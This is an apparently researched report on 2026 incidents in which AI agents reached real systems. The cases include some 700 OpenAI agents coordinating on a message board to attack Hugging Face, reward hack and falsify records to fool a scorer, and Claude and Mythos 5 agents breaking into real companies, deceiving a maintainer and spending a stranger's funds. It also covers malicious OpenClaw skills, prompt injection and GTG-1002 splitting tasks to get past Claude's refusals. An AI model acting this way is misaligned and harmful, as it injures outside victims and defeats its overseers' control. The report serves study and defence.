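On July 13 an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Anyone could post under any name, so the agents introduced digital signatures. An agent published a key, which others could use to check that later messages came from whoever held the matching secret key. By the end of the day 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. A signature could show that two messages had the same author, but not who the author was. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking it.

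### How some agents came to direct others

About ten hours after the founder's first message, a second agent with the same task arrived on the board. It had a much larger *budget*, the amount of work OpenAI allowed an agent before stopping it. The founder decided to hand over its work and sent its notes to the second agent.

The successor split the problem of fooling the scorer into several projects and began assigning other agents to them. During its active periods it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, the investigators found nine that had at some point received work that could be traced to the successor.

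The successor gained this position without a vote or formal appointment. It had the notes, plenty of time and a plan, and other agents mostly did as it asked. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why they treated requests from strangers as instructions. Agents also gained authority by producing useful results. The agent that first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers quickly became one of the main coordinators of the attack, in which the successor played only a minor part.

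It is harder to judge how much this organisation achieved. Together, the agents did things that one agent could not have done, particularly when an experiment ended the run of the agent that performed it. But they never found a general way past the imagined judge in the period the investigators studied. They also spent a lot of effort forecasting when their sandboxes would restart, and several confident predictions were wrong. Redwood Research acknowledges that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goals.

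### Agents that risked their own tasks

Several projects depended on experiments that could ruin an agent's chances of success. In some experiments, the agent had to shut down the program it was supposed to exploit and could not restore it. In others, the result would arrive only after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, so only other agents could benefit. The successor appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer.

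One volunteer agreed to try something that might crash its sandbox permanently. It promised to report back but sent no further messages. Over the next ten minutes the other agents grew more worried and eventually warned everyone not to repeat the test. Another agent went ahead after a coordinator said it would approve only if the agent accepted "permadeath". A third tried to put off an experiment it had promised to perform. A recruiter replied that the agent was poisoned anyway, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its promise. The agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget but that fairness required it to continue, though the investigators are not certain that it did.

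Cotra describes this as altruism towards peers and counts it among the biggest surprises of the investigation. The agents' reasoning was also quite calculating. Many volunteers thought they had already lost. One that still had a very large budget objected that stopping would forfeit its chance, then decided, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed the experiments with delayed results later dropped out of its own experiment because it estimated the risk to its score at above 10 percent and the likely benefit at below 5 percent.

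Self-interest does not explain all of their cooperation. Agents regularly shared discoveries that could not help them, and the investigators noticed no free-riding and very little explicit trading. A reader of Cotra's essay suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks and found communication useful. That explains the sharing of information well, but not why an agent would use the end of its run to produce a result it would never see.

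### Why 700 agents joined the attack

The founder first drew attention to Hugging Face on the morning of July 9, after noticing a dataset there that recorded another model's attempts at the related CyberGym test. The dataset's owner had to approve access, so the founder asked whether anyone had credentials. An agent called 38148c found some and later produced the first leak from Hugging Face's servers.

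After a second agent reproduced the leak and posted the method, hundreds of others left their projects to join in. The share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. The second figure covers only the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some participants may have helped only briefly.

An AI model working for the investigators read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, between about 08:00 and 09:00 on July 11, and labelled the reasons it found. An agent could have several.

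| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

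Only a quarter of the agents had reasons for joining that included an assignment or an agreed share of the work, so most seem to have joined on their own initiative. The model classified the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60 agents, and as getting solutions or other agents' runs for about 30. These motives overlap, because a record of another agent's run might also show how the scorer had treated it.

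Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. The successor hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the programs in the test, which would have let the agents swap in easier versions. The agents it sent to look found no connection.

The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. A transcript also shows only the reasons an agent wrote down, and other things may have influenced it. Still, Swarm traces reported searches of Hugging Face's internal messages, and those searches are consistent with the labels.

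The attack slowed down before Hugging Face shut the agents out. At about 01:30 on July 12, many agents stopped running at the same moment, and by early that day all eleven coordinators that the analysis ranked as most important had gone. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that something outside the agents' control ended the runs, since no agent had mentioned a shared deadline.

### Doubts that rarely stopped anyone

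The agents understood that the attack was not part of their task. In the transcripts the investigators checked for this, agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and none concluded that hacking Hugging Face was allowed. Some asked whether it was ethical. They usually carried on, and one explained why: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

However, one agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. Another had a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It held back on ethical grounds but kept using stolen credentials.

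In the clearest case of restraint, an agent dropped a plan to email the owner of a private dataset after another agent vetoed it. The first agent had found email credentials in the Modal customer's application and considered writing politely to the owner to ask for access. It was unsure whether this was appropriate, so it asked on the board for consent or a veto. Agent 38148c, which had found the Hugging Face credentials and produced the first leak, rejected the plan as social engineering, which means tricking a person into giving access. 38148c seems to have regarded deceiving a person as worse than breaking into a company's servers.

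That episode shows that agents could use the board to restrain one another as well as to recruit one another. It also shows who they thought had the authority to decide. The investigators searched all the agents' transcripts for any that considered alerting a human and found between three and six real examples, but none of these agents sent an alert. Some thought that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. The second reason is weak, because the agents had internet access by then and did not look for a way to report. A few raised their concerns on the board instead. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions to deceive the automated scorer, and succeeded in small tests.

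### Correlation and cause

OpenAI attributes the incident to four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The evidence is strongest for the role of impossible tasks. Only 22 percent of ExploitGym's tasks had never been solved, but OpenAI found that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one, and no more than about 15 of the 700 solved tasks were discussed.

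This is a correlation, and unsolved tasks differ from solved ones in other ways, such as how long agents work on them. But the transcripts also show that the founder tried its task, judged it impossible, looked for another route and then asked for help. The message board in May also began with an agent stuck on a task, though one unrelated to hacking, so agents can start a board without ExploitGym. ExploitGym's instructions to hack may still explain what the agents did once they had a board. Some readers on LessWrong think that OpenAI and others should stop using ExploitGym for this reason.

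OpenAI also found that agents with a higher *reasoning effort*, a setting that lets a model write more reasoning before it answers, were more likely to use the board. This comparison is closer to an experiment because OpenAI chose the settings, but its report does not show that agents at each setting had the same mix of tasks. An agent that works longer also has more time to find the board, so the result does not prove that extra reasoning made agents more willing to cooperate.

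The evidence from training is only suggestive. OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from runs that helped produce the research model and found that cheating became more common as training went on. In one run, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task. Unauthorised communication stayed about as frequent overall, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents were not supposed to have, rose sharply.

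OpenAI's training had rewarded some of this behaviour by mistake. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied the software and received a reward. In another, an agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, but the site had no option for this. The agent gained control of the machine, changed the time directly and also received a reward.

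Rewards like these make it plausible that training taught the research model to go out of bounds. But the same rise could occur if the model was just getting better at finding openings. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without the mistaken rewards, and it has published no such experiment. The research model was also in training while the earlier message board existed, so it may have learned to use a board by using that one.

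OpenAI also trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool, and believes this habit carried over to places where the tool was unavailable. It had trained the research model for persistence and collaboration in particular. Redwood Research estimates that about 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on that model and 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither organisation has published how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, so these shares do not show that the research model was more inclined to attack.

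Outside researchers have tested parts of this explanation on other models. In a reproduction of the incident, *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents contacted one another much more often when a sentence in their instructions said they had been trained to collaborate. The paper calls this possible "crude evidence" that such training increases unwanted coordination. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) found that agents began to coordinate when one line in their configuration listed a shared message board. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents coordinated through shared storage even though nobody had told them to collaborate or that other agents could use the storage.

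These experiments change one thing at a time, so they can show that encouragement increases coordination and that agents sometimes coordinate without it. They cannot show why the research model behaved as it did, because OpenAI has closed off access to it.

The agents' setup also made a large difference. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that models with the harness and instructions of its public products were over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The tests changed both together, so they do not show which mattered more. The results support the view of Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep, who responded to OpenAI's account by pointing out that humans had designed the experiment and lowered the guardrails.

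OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of events. That may be true of the attack, but the message boards were less unusual. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had generally tended to create such boards since at least May.

### What the investigators could not examine

The investigators were not allowed to pursue the causes very far. OpenAI set the period and agreed with them on seven questions, none of which covered how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also could not run the research model themselves.

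OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model, and allowed only thirty word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so many of the published thoughts are paraphrases. The investigators state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

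The investigators' records became much more complete over the three visits. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, selected by OpenAI, which covered around 30 percent of the activity in the attack. When they later picked 100 messages at random, they could link 99 of them to agents in the final set. Parts of many transcripts are still missing, and the investigators estimate that they have a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

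The investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves, since many ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacker had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

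The figure of 700 attackers and the list of motives depend on the model's judgement, so they deserve less trust than the number of messages, which comes mainly from direct searches of the board.

Several readers on LessWrong criticised the arrangement. One thought the team far too small and its questions far too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call a report independent if the company under investigation can redact it and decide whether to invite the investigators back. A third replied that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when their data proved inadequate. In Redwood Research's report, the investigators acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

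According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since called for outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and for those experts to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. With that access, they could test whether the research model had learned in OpenAI's training to look for other agents when it got stuck.

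## Other cases in which agents under test reached real systems

Two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its test records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three cases in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems.

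That search missed some runs. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth case from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. According to Anthropic's longer assessment in early September, it first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and a Claude model then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts this picked out. The wider search found the same four cases and no others of similar or worse severity. There may still be milder cases, or serious ones that the Claude model misjudged.

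All four cases happened in capture-the-flag tests built by Irregular, a security company that works with AI developers. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag, and it had switched off the filters used in its public products. In every run, one agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

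### What the four Claude models did

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it spent about 1,800 actions on the assigned target without success, then searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise and attacked it. Three other runs made the same mistake with the same company, and no agent stopped on the grounds that the target was real. Between them, the agents took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and one agent deleted a user's account.

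Claude Mythos 5 had to break into another fictional company. It uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most software written in Python, expecting the company's staff to install it. PyPI required an email address, so the model first spent hundreds of actions trying to get one, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. The package was online for less than an hour, but 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. The model was preparing another package when the session timed out.

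An unreleased Anthropic model worked on its exercise as intended until the test environment shut down the target machine at its 24-hour limit. The model searched for the missing machine, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application. It had inferred that the machines near its target belonged to other contestants. It eventually recognised the company's name, classified the company as out of scope and stopped.

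The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. The model tried to quit because it could no longer solve the exercise, but an error in Anthropic's harness kept the quit command from working. It tried to quit seven more times. It also got into an outsider's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information, and it continued until it had used up its token budget. It nearly always described the machines it attacked as part of the exercise.

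In three of these cases, the model turned to outside systems after making no progress with its assigned target, much as the founder of OpenAI's message board looked for help with a hopeless task. Mythos 5 fits this pattern less well. It was on the real internet by its thirtieth action and chose its plan soon afterwards. Anthropic thinks the plan may even have been the intended solution inside the simulation.

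A way to quit might have prevented at least one of the break-ins. Anthropic replayed the unreleased model's run from the point where its target disappeared, with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model quit within four turns in every replay.

### Whether the models knew the targets were real

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure because, judging by their written reasoning, the models had mostly thought they were attacking a simulation. In September, it withdrew the claim and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards whatever let them continue.

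Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' date was in 2026. Anthropic later showed the results of the model's tool calls, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be likely signs of a real system, while the model had clearly labelled only about 1 percent that way during the incident.

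Anthropic also replayed the run from the moment before the model committed to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it acted against outside systems about as often as before. It abandoned its original route to PyPI only after a direct statement that the machine was on the public internet.

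Opus 4.7 made a different mistake: it usually recognised that the company was real but thought it had permission to access the system. When Anthropic interrupted its run with questions, it answered that the company was real 89 percent of the time and that it had permission 75 percent of the time. More evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model engaged with the system from about 69 percent to 23 percent, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. A direct note from the operator cut the share to zero.

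The unreleased model was the newest of the three in the July disclosure and the only one to stop by itself, but that one lucky run is very weak evidence of progress. Anthropic had cautiously suggested from it that more advanced models might respond better. When Anthropic later replayed the moment at which the model recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of attempts.

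These replays also have weaknesses, because each starts from a transcript in which the model has already gone wrong, and other AI models graded most of the results. Anthropic is also judging its own products, but it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

Anthropic looked for causes in training and now calls one of its decisions a mistake. Some early training exercises gave the model an impossible task and rewarded it for accepting failure. Anthropic left these exercises out when it trained the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. In a new simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs. Of two later models, Opus 5 did so in 31 percent and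 Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent.

Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face breach, including the message board. None of the eight production Anthropic models tested in it attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in conditions that encourage reward hacking did so in 38 percent of runs. The result makes it more plausible that rewarding cheating can lead to such attacks, although the simulated flaws were easy to exploit and the model was not OpenAI's.

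### The open-source maintainer

The best-known case outside the two companies involves a volunteer who maintained open-source software. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Anthropic agents "coordinated while pressuring an open-source maintainer to merge malware". The primary account is the *Incident Report* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Unlike Anderson's summary, it describes a single agent, which used several fake identities to pressure the maintainer. The agent ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, but AISI was operating it.

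Between July 25 and 28, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks that it uses for hacking tests. In ten of those runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious sequence of actions, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers and used invented personas to argue for the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which relays a Reuters report, identifies the challenger as a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, whom the agent then tried to discredit from another account. The maintainer rejected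 the code. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

Separately, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. As in the OpenAI tests, agents that were supposed to work independently made contact through a service that happened to be available.

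AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI doubts that this explains everything, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. AISI cannot tell how far the agents understood that the people they were deceiving were real.

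### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's published cases

Not all of these agents had been told to hack. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Early on June 19, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models.

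OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after a review of what it described as billions of training and test runs. It waited until September 10 to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, when it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

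The damage seems to have been small. The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agent had seen only aggregated statistics, not individual records, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He also said that the system "has not been in any way compromised". That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's email, in which the company told the agency that its model had made the server carry out instructions, had read parts of the server's internal program files and had created a small test file there.

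OpenAI publishes a running list of cases in which its models misbehaved. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the list had 19 entries by mid-October. The earliest case dates from January and the latest from October 6, but most happened in May or June and came to light months later. In one, an agent bypassed the access controls of a government website that OpenAI did not name and downloaded 24 years of data about hospital beds. The agent repeatedly questioned in its reasoning whether this was ethical. An AI grader then marked some of its answers correct and others incorrect, so the grading did not consistently discourage the behaviour.

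In another case, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found publicly exposed access to a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. It used the funds to pay for something its task required, reasoning that they were "effectively abandoned". Like Opus 4.7, it treated being able to reach something as permission to use it.

### Open doors and broken ones

The cases differ most in how the agents got out and in who found out.

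| Case | Why the agents could reach outside systems | Agents involved | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | They broke the isolation, using unknown flaws | About 700 | Hugging Face, during the attack |
| Anthropic's four cases | Someone had misconfigured the test environment | One in each run | Anthropic, in later searches |
| AISI's test | AISI had opened the internet on purpose | One main agent, and others that reused its accounts | AISI's security team, within days; a student also spotted the code |
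| Medicare portal | Probably ordinary web access for research | One, as far as is known | OpenAI, in a later review |

The entry for the Medicare portal is an inference. OpenAI told Forlini's readers in its published report that it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, which suggests that it had previously allowed such agents online.

Better isolation would have prevented Anthropic's cases, and Anthropic agrees. It would have been harder to apply to AISI's test or to a research task, where the agent needs some access. In those settings the operator has to restrict which sites the agent can use and what it can do there, or watch it while it works. AISI's alert came from general security monitoring that detected odd traffic, and the team was still able to stop everything within an hour.

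Victims could not be relied on to detect the intrusions. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them, and Services Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI. The exception was Hugging Face, a technology company that detected an attack on it by hundreds of agents.

### Why the counts do not give a rate

Dividing the number of incidents by the number of runs may be misleading. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI found ten among 122, or about one in twelve. Nine of those ten came from Mythos 5's 43 runs, a rate of more than one in five.

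These figures differ by a factor of nearly 2,000 mainly because they measure different things. Anthropic's total includes every run in which a model might have been able to get online, across many models and exercises, whereas AISI's runs all had open internet access and used only two simulated networks. AISI's runs were also not independent, since some agents picked up accounts that others had left behind. Dividing Anthropic's seven known runs by 481 million transcripts would give an even smaller and less meaningful figure, because many of those transcripts come from runs in which this could not have happened.

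The organizations also count different things. Anthropic counts four runs against one company as a single incident, while AISI lists 19 actions from ten runs. OpenAI's 19 cases include one in which an AI grader tried to submit fraudulent reports, which is misconduct but not a break-in.

Companies decide what to disclose based on how they classify an event. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki as a message board and traded tips there on cheating in their tests. The Nightingale collective, an outside group of researchers, had discovered the activity. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI regarded the episode as misalignment similar to what it had already described, not as a security incident like the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI acknowledged that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting such behaviour. Within days, Fortune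 (2026) reported that researchers had found a dozen more websites affected by agents that seemed to be OpenAI's. A week later, OpenAI released its first six reports under a new disclosure process. The number of known cases rose that month because more people were looking and the reporting rules had changed, and it would have risen even if the agents' behaviour had stayed the same.

Collections of incidents also depend on what companies disclose. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, and 21 of them come from Anthropic's own reports on its models. This probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how badly its models behave. METR included only cases with enough detail to assess, so a company that discloses little will hardly appear.

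Even a complete count of incidents in these tests would not show how often they happen in everyday use, because most of the agents had instructions to hack and no safety filters, and several had a task they could not finish. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use for these reasons, and AISI sees no clear sign of it outside testing. The Medicare breach weakens that argument, since looking up medical spending is an ordinary request. But that agent also lacked the usual safeguards, and OpenAI has not published how many similar research tasks ended without incident.

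The disclosures show at least that agents from two developers repeatedly entered real systems without permission, and that often nobody knew for weeks or months. Estimating how often this happens in ordinary use would require a fixed definition of an incident, a known number of everyday tasks with comparable access, and a search of all those tasks or a random sample of them.

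## Agents in public use and attackers who use agents

Most public research on agents in everyday use concerns OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people install on their own computers. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes its design as of February 2026. Its gateway program runs on the owner's computer and connects to messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and iMessage. When the owner sends a message, the gateway collects the chat history, the agent's add-ons and a list of permitted tools, and passes them to a language model. The default agent can write code and run programs on the same computer where its owner may keep passwords and private documents.

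The owner of an OpenClaw agent decides how tightly to confine it. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) points out that users can switch off the sandbox and the check on a plug-in's digital signature. OpenClaw's weaknesses also matter to people who have never installed it, because commercial agents often borrow from open-source projects like it or start from a copy of their code.

### Skills from strangers

OpenClaw agents take on new kinds of work by installing *skills*. A skill is a package built around a text file of instructions, often with code attached, and most owners get them from an online marketplace called ClawHub. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) explains that an agent can combine a stranger's skill with the tools and scripts already on the machine, so a bad skill can affect tasks it has no obvious connection to. The agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill's file, so an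 attack through those instructions is not prompt injection.

Criminals soon exploited ClawHub. Koi Security, a security company, began auditing it in late January 2026, identified 341 malicious skills, and on February 1 disclosed a coordinated campaign now called ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that Antiy CERT, another security team, extended the analysis and by February 5 had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them.

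The skills installed programs that steal saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that software uses to log in to other services. Some contained instructions for the agent itself to find credentials and send them out. Trend Micro described a cruder version, in which a skill presented malware as a component it needed, an old trick for getting people to install things.

The attackers needed very little to run the campaign. Anyone with an instruction file and an account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub, and nobody checked who they were. The attackers chose names similar to those of popular skills and inflated their own download counts and ratings to rank above the genuine ones. The false download counts also make it difficult to estimate the number of victims. There is very good evidence that criminals targeted agent users in bulk, but no evidence of how many they robbed.

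Many skills are insecure without being malicious. *Taming OpenClaw* cites an audit by Liu and colleagues in which about 26 percent of community-contributed skills had security vulnerabilities, and notes that legitimate skills often expose credentials by accident. Such figures differ from the ClawHavoc numbers, which count skills written to steal, although people sometimes quote the two together.

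Researchers also found ways to hijack the agents directly. *Context Matters* (2026) cites a February report in The Hacker News about a flaw nicknamed ClawJacked, which let a malicious website take over an OpenClaw agent running on the visitor's computer. It also cites an OpenClaw security advisory about outsiders planting instructions in the program's logs, which an agent may later read. Reports like these show that a takeover was possible, but it is harder to determine whether one happened. This is partly because developers were still building tools to reconstruct why an agent had misbehaved, as *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* notes.

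### Moltbook

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) describes Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026, as a Reddit-style discussion forum restricted to AI agents. An agent joins by following a skill and receives an *API key*, the credential for posting under its name.

Within days the keys were exposed. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cites a Reuters report of February 2 on a "big security hole" that the security company Wiz had found in Moltbook. The title of Wiz's report, as listed in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), puts the number of exposed keys at 1.5 million. Another report cited there found that the open database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. This meant control of the agent's account, which is less than control of its owner's computer, but an intruder could still have used a popular account to put hostile text in front of many other agents. Meta bought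 Moltbook in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

Wiz found that the 1.5 million registered agents had only about 17,000 human owners. The site also could not verify that an AI had written a given post, so people may have written some of the widely shared posts in which agents seemed to plot against humans. *The Moltbook Illusion* attempts to separate human influence from behaviour that arose among the agents themselves.

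Despite that uncertainty, the posts show what agents on an open network are likely to read. *When Agents Talk* (2026) sorted the malicious activity on Moltbook into 74 classes and examined two spam campaigns in detail. *Got a Secret?* (2026), which summarises several earlier studies of the site, concludes that social engineering worked far better there than prompt injection and that hostile posts drew unusually high engagement. Agents warned one another about risky instructions, but inconsistently. Other researchers searched the posts for instructions that spread from agent to agent.

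Engagement with a post is a poor measure of the harm it causes. An agent may reply enthusiastically to a dangerous suggestion and never act on it, or it may ignore the post publicly but follow the suggestion on its owner's machine, where researchers cannot look. METR and Redwood Research could connect messages on OpenAI's improvised board to the actions of the agents that read them, but researchers studying Moltbook mostly have only the messages.

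Frequent posting can also easily be mistaken for cooperation. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes an "illusion of sociality", a gap between how much social output the agents produced and how much substance it had. Attention on the site was also very unequal. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* cites a study in which the top tenth of posts received 96.64 percent of all upvotes. A hostile post would usually have reached almost no agents, but the rare popular one could have reached a large part of the network.

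### The espionage campaign of 2025

People have also used agents to attack others. The best-known account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), about a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping its activity, banning accounts and notifying victims. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

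The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A person entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a system or testing a password. It handed these jobs to separate Claude agents, collected the results and decided what to do next. The agents kept notes in structured files so that work could resume after an interruption or pass to another operator. Most of their tools were ordinary open-source security-testing programs.

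Dividing the work this way also helped the attackers get past Claude's training to refuse harmful requests, because each job looked legitimate in isolation and no agent saw the whole plan. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were carrying out defensive tests. The agents in the Hugging Face breach found one another and organised their own attack, while those of GTG-1002 worked inside a structure that people had designed.

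Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Humans chose the targets and approved the main steps, including the move from scanning to attacking, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to steal. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes.

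The human share of the work in these examples depends on how work is measured. Humans probably did about 5 percent of it measured by time, but they made most of the decisions that determined who got hurt. Anthropic calls the campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", which fits the share of time much better than the share of decisions.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

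Outside experts doubted parts of Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could make these models do things that nobody else could. Others complained that Anthropic had published none of the usual technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other organisations check whether the same group had attacked them. Anthropic also corrected its public summary, which had first put the attack's speed at thousands of requests per second. The full report describes thousands of requests at the peak, at several operations per second.

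The complaint about missing evidence is still valid. The report names no victims and does not explain why Anthropic attributes the campaign to China. Anthropic could see what the group asked Claude to do, but not what the group did with other tools, so the 80 to 90 percent figure is an estimate based on only part of the operation. Anthropic also sells Claude to defenders, and the report ends by recommending AI for defence. But a company that only wanted to advertise would have little reason to reveal that spies had fooled its product or that the product made things up.

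Tentler's doubt about the models' ability is now less convincing. No human directed the Hugging Face breach, which makes Anthropic's account more believable in general. But the breach can't confirm how much Claude did for GTG-1002 a year earlier, when models were weaker.

Anthropic has continued to report misuse, publishing *Countering misuse of AI* in September 2026. Malpedia, a reference catalogue of malicious software, attaches 37 numbered group labels to that publication and also lists Anthropic's report on GTG-1002. The labels alone do not show how many of these groups used agents or broke into anything, and their number, like other counts of disclosed cases, does not give a rate of misuse.

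### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and used one of its own AI tools in the process. Binance published its findings on November 3. The following outline comes mainly from *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer did and who else was on the team. In September they invited a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, to interview at a fake company, using a coding test that contained malware.

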